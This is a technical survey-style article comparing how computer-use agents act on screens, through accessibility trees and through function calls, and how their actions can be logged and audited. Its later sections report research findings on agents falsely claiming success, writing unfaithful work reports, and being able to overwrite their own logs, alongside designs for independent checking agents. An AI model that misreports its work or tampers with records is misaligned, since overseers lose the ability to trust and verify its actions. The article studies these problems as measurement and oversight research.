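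Extra steps did not help much on DSAgentBench, although they could give agents time to correct their mistakes and so make a tree matter less. When the researchers raised the limit from 15 steps to 50 for GPT-4o with a tree, its score increased by 1.3 points.

None of these models is as strong as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and the benefit of a tree could shrink further as models improve. ComponentBench gives some support for this, since GPT-5.4 gained nothing overall from a tree. But Gemini 3 Flash, which scored highest on that benchmark when working from pixels, still gained 4.2 points with a tree.

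Linux leaderboards can make pixel control look more dependable than it is on other systems. In OS-Omni, GPT-6 Astra completed 89.6% of Linux tasks from screenshots, while people completed 74.6%. On iPhones, the model completed 33.3% and people completed 75.2%. The best result for any model was 41.7% on iPhones and 54.2% on Macs.

OS-Omni did not test whether trees would narrow those gaps. A tree might prevent some of the errors OS-Omni found, such as clicking a neighboring button. It would be less likely to help an agent that forgot to save a file, or the one that submitted the same transfer twice in a mock banking app.

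### When each view wins

A tree alongside a screenshot is most useful when the task is difficult and the page is crowded. On the tasks that ComponentBench's designers expected to be easiest, models averaged 87.7% with a tree and 83.0% from pixels. On those expected to be hardest, they averaged 71.4% and 49.5%. The shop's admin page has similar tables and repeated Refund buttons, so a tree could help even a model that points well, provided that the labels are correct.

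Agents do better with pixels when the tree is missing or misleading, and a strong model may do slightly better with them on a simple page. In ComponentBench, there were 52 tasks that models generally passed with pixels but failed with a tree, and 123 that they generally passed with a tree but failed with pixels. Pixels can also be faster. GPT-5.4 averaged 23 seconds per successful task with pixels and 32 with a tree. GPT-5 mini, which pointed badly, was much slower with pixels, averaging 72 seconds compared with 32 with a tree.

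Marks are the hardest of the three to justify. In ComponentBench, all six models did worse with marks than with a tree. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, the two best at pointing relative to their other scores, also did worse with marks than with a plain screenshot. Harnesses usually get the marks from an accessibility tree or the DOM, so when marks are available, the agent could often read the text instead. Marks may still make sense when a model points badly and the full text would be too long.

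Browser Use works well for forms, editors and date pickers, but poorly for dragging. A harness can give the agent more than one way of acting, though. The agent can then click "Refund" by reference, which avoids hitting the row below, and switch to mouse coordinates to drag a card across the screen.

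## Function calls and the screen compared, and agents that use both

Function calls are hard to compare fairly with the GUI because tests of the two usually differ in their tasks, starting files and verifiers as well as in the interface. One interface may score higher only because its tasks were easier.

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed those differences by giving agents the same 440 desktop tasks through either the GUI or a command-line interface (CLI). The best GUI agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best CLI agent passed 48.2%.

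### How the test worked

The tasks cover 18 applications, including an audio editor, a spreadsheet program, 3D design software and Chrome. Many originally named the menus to open, so the researchers rewrote them to describe only the desired result. They also dropped tasks that made sense through only one interface. An agent passes a task only if the final state satisfies every check in the verifier.

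The GUI agents saw screenshots, used the mouse and keyboard, and were not allowed to open a terminal. The CLI agents used CLI-Anything, an open-source project that packages an application as a set of commands called skills, such as one that adds a labelled box to a diagram. These agents were allowed to read files but not to edit them directly or write a program to do so. Only the prompts imposed these rules, so the comparison depends on the agents having obeyed them.

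The restriction on code also makes this command line weaker than the one many agents use in practice, where they can write a script when no command fits. Zhou and colleagues warn that their scores do not show what an unrestricted agent could do.

The gap of 11 points between the best agents hides a larger one, because the best GUI agent ran GPT-5.4 and the best CLI agent ran the newer GPT-5.5. Three models worked on both sides (percentage of tasks passed):

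| Model | GUI | CLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1 | 25.2 |

When the same model used both interfaces, the GUI led by 24 to 35 points. GPT-5.5 passed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 through the CLI and might have done better through the GUI too, but the researchers did not test it there. Some of the GUI's lead may come from the harnesses, since the CLI agents ran in the coding tools Codex and Claude Code.

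The CLI was much faster. Its best agent averaged 188 seconds per task, compared with 456 for the best GUI agent.

### Repairing the missing commands

To find out how much of the gap came from missing commands, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare every check in the verifiers with the code behind the skills. The original skills could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. GPT-5.5 then repaired or added skills until the set could satisfy every check. When the best CLI agent attempted the tasks again with these skills, it passed 69.3%.

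| Type of work | GUI, GPT-5.4 | CLI, GPT-5.5 | CLI after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual design | 47.1 | 54.9 | 66.7 |
| Audio | 73.5 | 42.9 | 81.6 |
| Notes and references | 42.9 | 22.4 | 81.6 |
| 3D design | 46.9 | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2 | 9.8 | 48.8 |
| Documents | 51.3 | 64.1 | 56.4 |
| Video | 60.5 | 60.5 | 86.8 |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1 | 47.2 | 41.7 |
| Presentations | 78.1 | 46.9 | 65.6 |
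| Video calls | 70.0 | 50.0 | 95.0 |
| Game development | 84.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Web | 88.2 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| All tasks | 59.1 | 48.2 | 69.3 |

The 69.3% is an upper bound on what this agent would gain from more complete skills. GPT-5.5 could read the verifiers while it repaired the skills, so it knew which results the test would check. A developer writing commands for an application doesn't know what users will ask for and will leave some gaps. The repaired skills might also fail on new tasks. A better model could do more with the same commands, so the figure isn't a limit on function calls in general.

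The repairs also helped less than expected from the researchers' analysis of the failures. The researchers read 80 failed runs by the best CLI agent and attributed 93.8% of them to missing or faulty skills. If that share held for all 228 or so failures, about 214 had this cause. But after the repairs, failures fell by only about 93. In some runs, the agent would probably have made other mistakes later even if it had had the missing commands. In others, it may not have found the new commands or combined them correctly.

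Spreadsheet and document scores even fell after the repairs. The drops amount to only two or three tasks each, so they could be chance.

### How each side failed

Most of the CLI failures began with something the commands didn't cover. In one task, the agent had to change Audacity's default sample format, a setting for recording quality. No command could change it, so the agent changed a different setting with a plausible name.

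Commands can also omit defaults that the GUI supplies. When a person adds a sphere in FreeCAD, a 3D design program, the program gives it the internal name "Sphere", and the person can then give it a different label. A CLI agent that had to label a sphere "Planet" made "Planet" the internal name as well. The verifier looked for an object named "Sphere", so it marked the task as failed even though the sphere existed.

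The GUI agent failed for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues attributed 61.3% of 80 failed runs to carrying out a procedure badly, for example by skipping a confirmation or stopping early, and 38.7% to not finding the right control. Many runs had both problems but received only one label, so the shares are rough.

In one of these runs, the agent had to export a list of labels from Audacity. It created the labels correctly and went through an export dialog, but the file did not exist, and the agent finished without checking for it.

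The GUI agents also struggled with long constructions. One task asked for a diagram with four pages of labelled boxes and arrows. The GUI agents reached their step limit with most of the diagram missing, while the CLI agents created the pages and boxes with direct commands. Commands can do this because a diagram's file is mostly a list of shapes and connections.

A written procedure made the GUI agent faster but hardly improved its pass rate. For 176 tasks, the researchers gave it the menu paths, the order of the steps and the confirmations to expect. GPT-5.4's average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, and its pass rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%. Most of its failures probably came from mistakes in carrying out the steps rather than from not having the right procedure.

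### Why another test finds almost no gap

Aggarwal and Welleck compared on-screen controls with an API on a sample of tasks from each of the four competitions their agent entered. The agent used the same model and the same underlying operations with both.

| Task | API | GUI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk to a described place in a simulated building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Find a destination with help from a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
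| Select part of a scanned room | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Mark the described objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The rows use different measures, each on a scale of 0 to 100, so scores can be compared only within a row. The largest difference between the interfaces is four points, and each did better on two of the tasks.

Function coverage is probably the main reason this result differs from the one in *GUI vs. CLI*. The researchers built the software themselves and gave both interfaces the same operations, so the API had no missing functions. CLI-Anything had to cover large existing applications and left out much of their behavior.

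How much the interface affects the result also depends on the task. In a scanned room, the agent has to recognize a drawer handle, which is equally hard whether it then clicks a button or calls a function. The interface has more effect in a spreadsheet, where much of the work is changing cells.

The third difference is the age of the models. Screen agents were much worse at pointing in 2024, when Song, Xu and colleagues proposed API-based web agents in *Beyond Browsing*. Aggarwal and Welleck describe those screen agents as lagging far behind agents with APIs made for the task. They later tested computer-use agents on software engineering in *Programming with Pixels*, and the gap between agents with only a GUI and agents that also had APIs narrowed with successive Claude models. They also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 test by the company NeoCognition, in which the strongest agents did at least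 as well through GUIs as through APIs.

Even an agent that points accurately can need far more steps and tokens to use a GUI than an API. *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, a test by the company Reflex, compared the two on a job in an admin panel. The agent needed 53 steps and 551,000 tokens through the screen, and 8 calls and 12,000 tokens through an API. The exact ratio means little, because Reflex promotes automatically generated APIs and tested only one application.

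When a test has a time limit, that difference in speed can also affect success rates. *MCPWorld* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same tasks through the GUI, through MCP tools and through both, and stopped any attempt that reached 300 seconds. The best GUI agent in *GUI vs. CLI* took longer than that on average, so a similar limit would have made it fail some of the tasks it completed.

### Giving a GUI agent some tools

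An agent that has both interfaces could call a function where one exists and use the screen for everything else. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OSWorld-MCP* by adding 158 tools to OSWorld's desktop tasks, so that the agent could click, type or call a tool at each step. They judged that tools could make 250 of the 361 tasks substantially more efficient.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed, averaged over three runs of up to 50 steps.

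| Agent | GUI only | GUI and tools | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8 | 25.2 | +12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 27.2 | +13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9 | 14.8 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8 | 39.1 | +5.3 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0 | 38.4 | +4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1 | 43.3 | +3.2 |
| Agent S2.5 | 47.1 | 49.5 | +2.4 |

Tools gave the most help to agents that were bad at using the screen, except Qwen2.5-VL, which was poor at using both tools and the screen. The gains may be larger than they would be in ordinary use, because some of the tools were made from solutions to the test tasks. OpenAI's o3 wrote programs to solve the OSWorld tasks, and the researchers turned 72 working programs into candidate tools. Reviewers removed those that fitted only one task, but the rest were still based on tasks that the agents would face.

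The harness normally showed the model only the tools for the application in use. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 158 tool descriptions at once, its score with a 15-step limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Shuffling the descriptions also changed the score, raising it to 22.7%.

Jia and colleagues also report a "tool invocation rate", which reached only 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. This sounds as if the model ignored tools most of the time, but the rate counts only successes:

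rate = (tool-friendly tasks solved with a tool + other tasks solved without one) ÷ all tasks

Any failed task lowers the rate, even if the agent called the right tool. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 43.3% of the tasks, so it took the route that the reviewers had marked as suitable on about 84% of those (36.3 ÷ 43.3). By this measure it chose quite well, at least when it succeeded.

### When tools lower the score

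*ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study on the same benchmark, found that tools usually made agents worse. It tested six models on the 333 tasks that can be completed.

| Model | GUI only | GUI and tools | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.0 | 28.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.1 | 38.1 | −3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.7 | 43.5 | −4.2 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 52.6 | 40.5 | −12.1 |
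| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 48.4 | −13.5 |
| ToolCUA-8B | 42.9 | 46.8 | +3.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 appears in both tables, and its scores with tools are almost identical (43.3% and 43.5%). The disagreement comes from its scores without tools, which were 40.1% in one study and 47.7% in the other. Jia and colleagues ran every model in a harness designed for a different agent, GUI-Owl, and acknowledged that this could have affected some models' results. If that harness lowered Claude's score without tools, tools would have appeared to help it more than they did. The two studies also used slightly different tasks.

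Tools did save steps for most of the models that lost accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 23.3 steps without tools and 19.1 with them, but its accuracy fell. Hu and colleagues attribute the losses to models' failure to switch between tools and the screen at the right times. Tools can also hurt strong GUI agents more, since each tool call may replace clicks that would have worked.

ToolCUA-8B, the only model that gained, is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that the researchers trained to switch between function calls and the screen. They started with recordings of successful work on the screen. They used another AI model to create tools that could replace parts of each recording, such as one call that opens Chrome's language settings instead of several clicks. That model also predicted what each call would return, and the researchers kept the call only if the prediction matched the real screenshot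 at the end of the replaced clicks.

They then put some of the clicks back and removed the corresponding tools from the list. Training on these incomplete sets taught the model to continue on the screen when the tool it needed was missing.

The model then trained on a live desktop. Besides the reward for completing a task, it received a bonus for using a tool on tasks where tools help and for using none where they don't. A second bonus favored short runs. When the group average was 20 steps, a successful 15-step attempt earned 1.25 times the basic length bonus, and a successful 25-step attempt earned about 0.61 times. Failed attempts earned neither bonus, so the model got no bonus for calling tools unless it also completed the task.

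The trained model called a tool on about a third of the tool-friendly tasks it solved, compared with about 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet the trained model did better with tools and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse, so a high rate of tool use is weak evidence that an agent uses tools well.

### Ignored tools and empty successes

*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, using the same harness and tools. The "Thinking" version, unlike the "Instruct" version, writes out its reasoning before it acts. Over five runs of 309 tasks, access to the tools raised the Thinking version's average score from 30.5% to 34.5% and lowered the Instruct version's from 25.4% to 19.5%.

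The Thinking version still called tools on only 55 (23.9%) of the 230 tasks where at least one could help. For the media player VLC, tools could help on 16 of the 17 tasks, but neither version ever called one.

The Instruct version called tools on even fewer tasks and sometimes made up tool names. It also stopped and wrongly reported success on 33.0% of the tasks, compared with 21.7% for the Thinking version. Written reasoning may explain the difference, but the two versions also had different training.

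Some of the change in scores did not come from tool calls. Neither version called any tools in VLC, the image editor GIMP, the mail program Thunderbird or Chrome. Yet when tools were available elsewhere, the Instruct version's score in GIMP fell from 57.7% to 34.6%, and the Thinking version's score in VLC rose from 24.7% to 40.0%. The scores for each application imply that these four account for about half of the Instruct version's loss and 45% of the Thinking version's gain. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and ordinary variation between runs.

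They then tried to train the model to use tools more. The Thinking version earned a bonus for each new call to a tool that can make changes, provided the call ran without an error. The bonus did not depend on whether the call had any effect or whether the model completed the task. Its use of tools on spreadsheet tasks rose from 3% to 33%, but it did no better on tasks it had not been trained on.

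The problem was in the calls themselves. Nearly all ran without an error, but none of 23 find-and-replace calls that used search patterns had the intended effect, and neither did any of 16 calls to convert a file's format. When a pattern matched nothing, the server reported success without changing anything. In the refund example, this is like `refund_order` returning "completed" without refunding any money.

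This may also explain why ToolCUA-8B learned more. It was first trained on worked examples of tool calls, and it received its bonuses only when the whole task succeeded. When Hu and colleagues left out the worked examples, the model completed more tasks as training went on but hardly learned to call tools.

### How StateAct chooses a route

A developer can also build the choice into the harness. In CoAct-1, a 2025 system, one agent assigns parts of the task to a programmer or a GUI operator and treats the two as equals. StateAct (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses code unless there is a reason not to.

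The main StateAct agent has a command shell, Python, a file editor and a checklist, but no mouse or keyboard control. It first finds where the application keeps its data. The model can often give the location without a search, for example where a mail program stores messages. Otherwise, the agent searches the disk and looks inside any databases it finds.

The main agent uses code to read and change data that it can reach. It gives work on web pages to a browser agent, which reads the DOM as text, runs scripts and clicks elements by selector.

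The main agent turns to a GUI agent when it has looked for a file, database or page structure and found none, or when the step exists only on the screen, such as dragging a selection on a canvas or closing a dialog that scripts can't reach. The GUI agent receives only its own part of the task, takes up to 50 turns and returns a short report, so its screenshots don't fill the main agent's memory.

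When the main agent tries to finish, a separate checking agent inspects the computer. It receives the user's original instruction but not the main agent's plan, history or explanation, so the main agent cannot mislead it with a confident but mistaken account. It can run commands and read files, but the harness blocks its editing tools. If the checking agent finds a fault, the main agent has to fix it, and this can happen up to three times.

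On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 26.9% of the 108 tasks with StateAct and 20.6% with a standard screenshot harness. StateAct cost $7.80 per task, compared with about $72 for the screenshot harness. Newer models have scored higher, but this comparison uses the same model with both harnesses.

The main agent called the GUI agent on only 28 tasks, and these calls made up 1.1% of its steps. But one call can start dozens of GUI actions, so the GUI agent accounted for about 11% of all model turns. Counting partial credit, the average score was 61.6% with the GUI agent and 45.9% without it. The same model averaged 54.8% when it worked from screenshots.

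Giving control of the screen to a separate agent also seems to help. When Yang and colleagues removed the separate GUI agent and let the main agent control the screen directly, the average fell to 51.3%. This resembles the losses in *ToolCUA*, where models that could freely mix both kinds of action often did worse than with only one kind. The drop could also have come from screenshots crowding out other information in the main agent's memory.

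The benefit varies by benchmark. A post announcing *StateAct* reports that it raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 80.9% to 81.9% on OSWorld-Verified, where the model already did well from screenshots. On the phone benchmark MobileWorld, the score rose from 51.3% to 70.1%.

### When the two routes disagree

An agent that uses both function calls and the screen can make an error that is less likely when it uses only one. Suppose the agent refunds order 1042 through the shop's API while the admin page is open in a browser. The page loaded before the refund, so it still shows the order as not refunded. If a GUI agent checks that page, it will report that the refund is missing, and the main agent may issue another.

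Files can cause a similar problem. Suppose the main agent uses Python to add the day's refunds to a spreadsheet that is also open in LibreOffice. The window still holds the old version, so if the GUI agent then changes a chart's color and saves the file, it may overwrite the new figures. Likewise, code that reads the file will miss anything the GUI agent has typed but not saved.

Yang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy of the calendar file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar application's own data contained only 8. An agent that looked only at the downloaded file would have concluded that the import had worked. The agent that checked the work read the application's data and sent the task back.

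For this reason, StateAct's checking agent must find the file or database the task concerns, and it rejects evidence found only in a side file the main agent created. For tasks about appearance, such as a slide's layout, the screen is better evidence, because a file can contain all the right values and still look wrong.

Removing screenshots to save tokens can make disagreements between a function call's result and the screen harder to notice. Fan and colleagues tested a harness rule that replaced the screenshot after each successful tool call with a short note. Combined with keeping two past screenshots instead of four, the rule cut input by about a third but lowered the Thinking version's score by 3.9 points. Most of the loss came from the shorter history. But the harness counted any call that ran without an error as successful, so after a find-and-replace that matched nothing, it removed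 the screenshot that would have shown the unchanged text.

Reading the right data doesn't catch every mistake either. StateAct's checking agent approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It could usually tell when a file was missing or an import was incomplete, but it had no answer key. If the main agent had put all 14 events in the calendar but miscalculated the time of one, the checking agent would have noticed only by working out the correct time itself.

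## What each interface leaves in the log

StateAct's checking agent inspects the computer as soon as the main agent tries to finish. Someone investigating a customer's complaint two weeks later usually has only the trace, and how much they can learn from it depends heavily on the interface the agent used.

### One refund, four log entries

A harness might record the refund on order 1042 in any of these ways:

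```
function call       refund_order {"order_id": 1042, "amount": 30}
accessibility tree  browser_click {"target": "e57"}
DOM selector        getByRole('row', { name: '1042' })
                      .getByRole('button', { name: 'Refund' }).click()
pixel control       click (1180, 412)
```

The function call is the easiest to read. It gives the operation, the order and the amount, although a reader needs the tool's definition to know that 30 means dollars. The entry can't show whether the customer meant a different order, and it shows whether the refund went through only if it includes the returned result.

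The other three entries only open the refund form, so the log needs more entries for typing the amount and confirming it.

A log entry that records only a click on `e57` doesn't show what the agent clicked. The accessibility tree from that moment would identify it as the Refund button in Maria Lopez's row, but wouldn't include a warning that appeared only on the screen. In an example log of an online checkout in Playwright's *Tracing*, the entry for filling in the form gives field names and values, such as "Name" and "Alice Smith". The next entry is a click on `e40`, presumably the button that pays. Playwright can also save screenshots, network traffic, and the DOM before and after each action, but only if someone turns tracing on.

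The selector is readable because it mentions order 1042 and the Refund button, but it records only what the agent asked the browser to find. If the page listed only order 21042, the browser would have clicked the button in that row, and the log would still show 1042. This entry alone wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a copy of the DOM from just before the click would.

To interpret the coordinates, a reader needs the screenshot and the scale they use. In the earlier example, the model wrote (879, 307) for a shrunken image and the harness clicked at (1180, 412). Someone who marks the first pair on a full-size screenshot will look at the wrong part of the page. Even the correct screenshot may not show what the click hit, because the page can change before the agent acts, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Atomicity for Agents* (2026).

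### When the page has changed

Playwright guarantees that a reference is unique only within a single snapshot. Other harnesses simply number the controls from the top of the page each time. If a new order arrives at the top of the shop's table between two steps, the numbers move:

```
step 12   [13] Refund, order 1041   [14] Refund, order 1042
step 16   [14] Refund, order 1041   [15] Refund, order 1042
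```

The log entry "click 14" refers to order 1042 at step 12 and order 1041 at step 16. A reader who matches the entry to the wrong snapshot could conclude that the agent refunded the wrong customer.

Opening the live page doesn't help much. The shop may have removed the Refund button once the refund went through, and an old selector may match nothing or a different control after a redesign.

A harness can avoid most of this by looking up the reference at the moment of the click and writing down what it found:

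```
click e57 = button "Refund", row "1042 Maria Lopez $80.00"
```

This adds a few dozen characters and stays readable after the page has gone. It repeats any mistake in the page's labels, though.

### Action, effect and account

A trace can contain an action, an effect and an account of the same event. The action is what the agent sent, such as a click on "Confirm refund". The effect is what changed, such as a new $30 refund in the shop's database. The account is what the agent wrote about the event, such as "I have refunded $30 on order 1042."

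Any of these can be wrong or missing while the others look fine. If the connection drops after the shop issues the refund, the agent may report a failure even though the customer has the money. The action can also change before it reaches the application, as with the harness that typed ">" when the model's request contained "<". A log that stores only the model's request would not show that mistake.

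*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between recording an action and recording enough to reconstruct it. Its example is a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the returned data. By that standard, a list of mouse coordinates without screenshots is inadequate because it records every click but rarely lets a reader work out what the agent clicked on.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) records the model's proposed action and the action's effects in separate fields. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning varies between models and may raise privacy problems. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends keeping any reasoning that is available. There is a good case for keeping it because it may explain why an agent chose order 1043, but it belongs with the agent's own account of events because the model wrote it.

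The program that writes the log should be outside the agent's control, because an agent with a command shell might otherwise overwrite its own log, even by accident. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* also suggests hash chains, in which each entry contains a code calculated from the previous one, so that later changes to any entry are detectable. A hash chain cannot show that an entry was correct when the harness wrote it.

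### Comparing the state before and after

The most direct way to record an effect is to compare the data before and after the agent's work. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this with working copies of four services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Each copy keeps its data in database tables. The software saves every table before and after a run and produces three lists:

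- added: rows that exist only afterwards
- deleted: rows that existed only before
- modified: rows with the same identifier but different contents

For the refund, the comparison might look like this:

```
added      refunds   R-889: order 1042, amount 30
modified   orders    1042: total refunded 0 -> 30
deleted    (none)
```

If the agent had also refunded order 1043, the refund would appear even if nobody had thought to check for it. The agents in Agent-Diff all wrote code that called APIs, but the comparison doesn't include their actions, so it would work equally well for an agent using a mouse.

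Each of the benchmark's 224 tasks specifies the expected changes, including how many rows should change and what they should contain. In one task, the agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy and tag the other. An agent that deletes the wrong copy still deletes one file, but the deleted row shows which one.

An agent's changes are harder to identify in a live system. Agent-Diff runs each agent in its own isolated copy, but clerks in a real shop keep changing orders while the agent works. If the agent had its own login, the shop could separate the changes by account. With WebMCP, the agent may be using a clerk's login, so its changes would look like the clerk's.

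Some effects don't appear in the tables. For example, reading 400 customers' addresses doesn't change any table. Agent-Diff's copies also leave out notifications, which don't matter for its scores but would matter to a customer who received an email about a mistaken refund. A single comparison at the end of a run doesn't show which action caused each change. Comparing the tables after every action would show this but take more computation.

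For commands and scripts, a comparison of the files before and after the run may be the only useful record. An entry such as `python3 fix_refunds.py` is a function call, but it shows only a file name. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an AI research assistant that treats commands as opaque for this reason and compares the working folder before and after each one. Saving the script's text would also help, but a reader would still have to work out what the script did with that day's data.

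### What two screenshots reveal

An agent booking a flight on an airline's website can't compare the airline's database before and after the booking. If it uses pixel control, the log may have only screenshots to show what happened.

In *Desktop-Delta Bench*, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) tested whether models can work out an action from such screenshots. They recorded people doing office work on a Linux desktop, then gave eight models 1,550 pairs of screenshots taken just before and just after an action. The models had to decide whether the person had clicked, dragged, scrolled, typed or pressed a key command, and give the details of the action.

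Gemini 3.6 Flash did best overall, with F1 scores of 0.96 for clicks, 0.93 for typing, 0.75 for drags, 0.70 for scrolling and 0.66 for key commands. An F1 score of 1 means no missed cases and no false ones. It identified the exact key command in only 46.4% of cases, and no other model did better. Some key commands barely change the screen, and saving a file may not change it at all.

Real logs would probably be harder, because reviewers had removed the 43% of candidate pairs that didn't point to a single action. But the models saw neither the task nor a list of actions, and someone reading a normal trace would have both.

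In another test, the models had to put three screenshots from the same recording in order. The best score was 65.1%, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Sometimes one of the three images came from a different recording. Claude Opus 4.8 spotted the stray image in 97.1% of those cases but gave a completely correct answer in only 51.4%. When it found the stray image, it ordered the other two correctly only about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A log should therefore store the time of every screenshot and the action that came before it, since a model may not be able to work them out later.

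*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) gives a model the action and two screenshots, with markers drawn where the agent clicked or dragged. The model is told to describe what changed and not to assume success without clear evidence. These descriptions could help a reader find the right place in a long trace, but they are still a model's account of the action's effect.

### What agents' summaries contain

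Developers who give an agent a task often read only the agent's closing summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

Much of that gap comes from length, since the median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims. The method also matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated 15 files" would match only one. Still, the summaries gave little idea of the process. A model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from a summary alone averaged an F1 score of 0.20.

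Some claims had no matching action in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files. Another said it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but its log had no push command. Both mistakes are easy to find because the log records commands by name. If the first agent had been clicking around a code editor, a log of click coordinates wouldn't show whether it had run the tests.

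Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that summaries resembled the agent's original plan more closely as its actions departed from that plan. They measured this by subtracting the share of the summary's steps that fit the log from the share that fit the plan:

drift = fit with plan − fit with log

This score rose with the distance between plan and log (correlation 0.55), partly because of how the score is defined. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, any sequence in the summary that fits the plan must also fit the log, so the score cannot be above zero. The drift may be real, but the correlation probably overstates it.

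Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found that 37.2% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and found that 69.3% overstated the agent's success.

In one case, the agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The edit was in the log and the agent described it correctly, but the code skipped every instruction because each one began with a comment, so the tables were never created. The user found out after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

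A model can catch many of these claims if it has the log. The same study's detector compares each claim with the earlier record. Its average F1 score was 93.1%, about 13 points higher than that of a model that was only asked to look for unfaithful claims.

Both studies cover only coding agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 10.3% of user-reported failures involved an agent misreporting its actions, but this doesn't show how often agents misreport in general. Evidence about agents that work on the screen is harder to collect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered using GUI-Odyssey, a collection of recorded GUI tasks, but it stores only the type and coordinates of each action, not the agent's own text.

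### Several actions, one screenshot

OpenAI's current computer-use tool, unlike its earlier one, lets an agent take several actions between screenshots. This saves time but leaves gaps in the visual record.

Suppose the agent clicks the amount box, types 30 and clicks "Confirm refund" in one batch. The log has a screenshot of the form before the agent typed and another of the page after the refund. If the form reset the amount to the full $80 just before the last click, neither screenshot shows it. The log still contains the typed "30", so the refund looks correct.

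In 1,105 test runs of an agent trained with *CUA-Gym* (2026), the most common batch was typing followed by a key press (3,942 cases), and the second was moving the mouse and then scrolling (1,052). Together they made up about three quarters of all batches. Scrolling is usually harmless, but if the key pressed after typing is Enter, the agent may submit a form before any screenshot shows it filled in.

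The amount of visual evidence can also depend on the model. In the experiments for *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 always batched its actions, while Claude models did so only when the researchers enabled it. Batching also makes step counts less informative. Aggarwal and colleagues count clicking, typing and pressing Enter in one request as one step but three actions.

A harness could save a screenshot after every action without sending the extra ones to the model. This would use no more tokens, but it would take more disk space and require a brief pause before each screenshot.

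### How Tactile records a target and a check

TACTILE, the tool layer from Liu and colleagues, uses an accessibility node's own action instead of a simulated click when possible. It also records whether the agent found each target through the accessibility tree, text recognized in a screenshot, or the appearance of a screen region. After an action that should change something, TACTILE checks the application again and records how strongly the new evidence indicates that the action succeeded.

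In simplified form, the click on the admin page and a click in the shop's old stock program might produce these entries:

```
target   button "Refund", row "1042 Maria Lopez $80.00"
source   accessibility tree
action   native press
check    form "Refund order 1042" opened: confirmed

target   text "Refund" at (1180, 412)
source   text recognized in screenshot
action   mouse click
check    screen changed, order number unreadable: weak
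```

The second entry tells a reviewer where to look more closely. In an ordinary log, the two clicks could look equally certain.

Tactile gives the model a short list of possible targets but saves the full observation separately. If the agent clicks the wrong button, a developer can find out whether the right one was missing from the tree, removed by a filter or available but not chosen. In one recorded run, an agent scheduled a Zoom meeting and left eleven snapshots. The first listed 52 possible targets, and the one with the date picker open contained 468 elements.

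On a set of macOS tasks, Tactile raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 41.1% to 50.0%. The results for three other agents are less convincing, because their scores with Tactile used the best outcome for each task from three settings, including the run without Tactile, and so could not fall below the baseline. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the richer traces helped people find mistakes. They acknowledge that some applications give no reliable feedback after an action, in which case Tactile can record only that the outcome is unknown.

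### Storage and private data

If a screenshot takes 500 kilobytes and a text entry takes 500 bytes, a task with 300 actions would need 150 megabytes for screenshots and 150 kilobytes for text. At 1,000 such tasks a day, the screenshots would fill 150 gigabytes. Saving the DOM may not take much less space than saving screenshots, because a large page can contain hundreds of kilobytes of text, although text compresses well.

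Privacy is often the bigger problem. A screenshot taken to document the refund on order 1042 also shows the names and purchases of every other customer in the table. *CAPED* (2026) calls this incidental exposure, meaning that private content unrelated to the task becomes visible because the agent works from screenshots.

Automatically blurring private information in screenshots is difficult. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) contains 4,080 screenshots from 241 agent runs, with the private regions marked. Models could often tell that a screenshot contained private information but had trouble locating it exactly and deciding whether the task required it.

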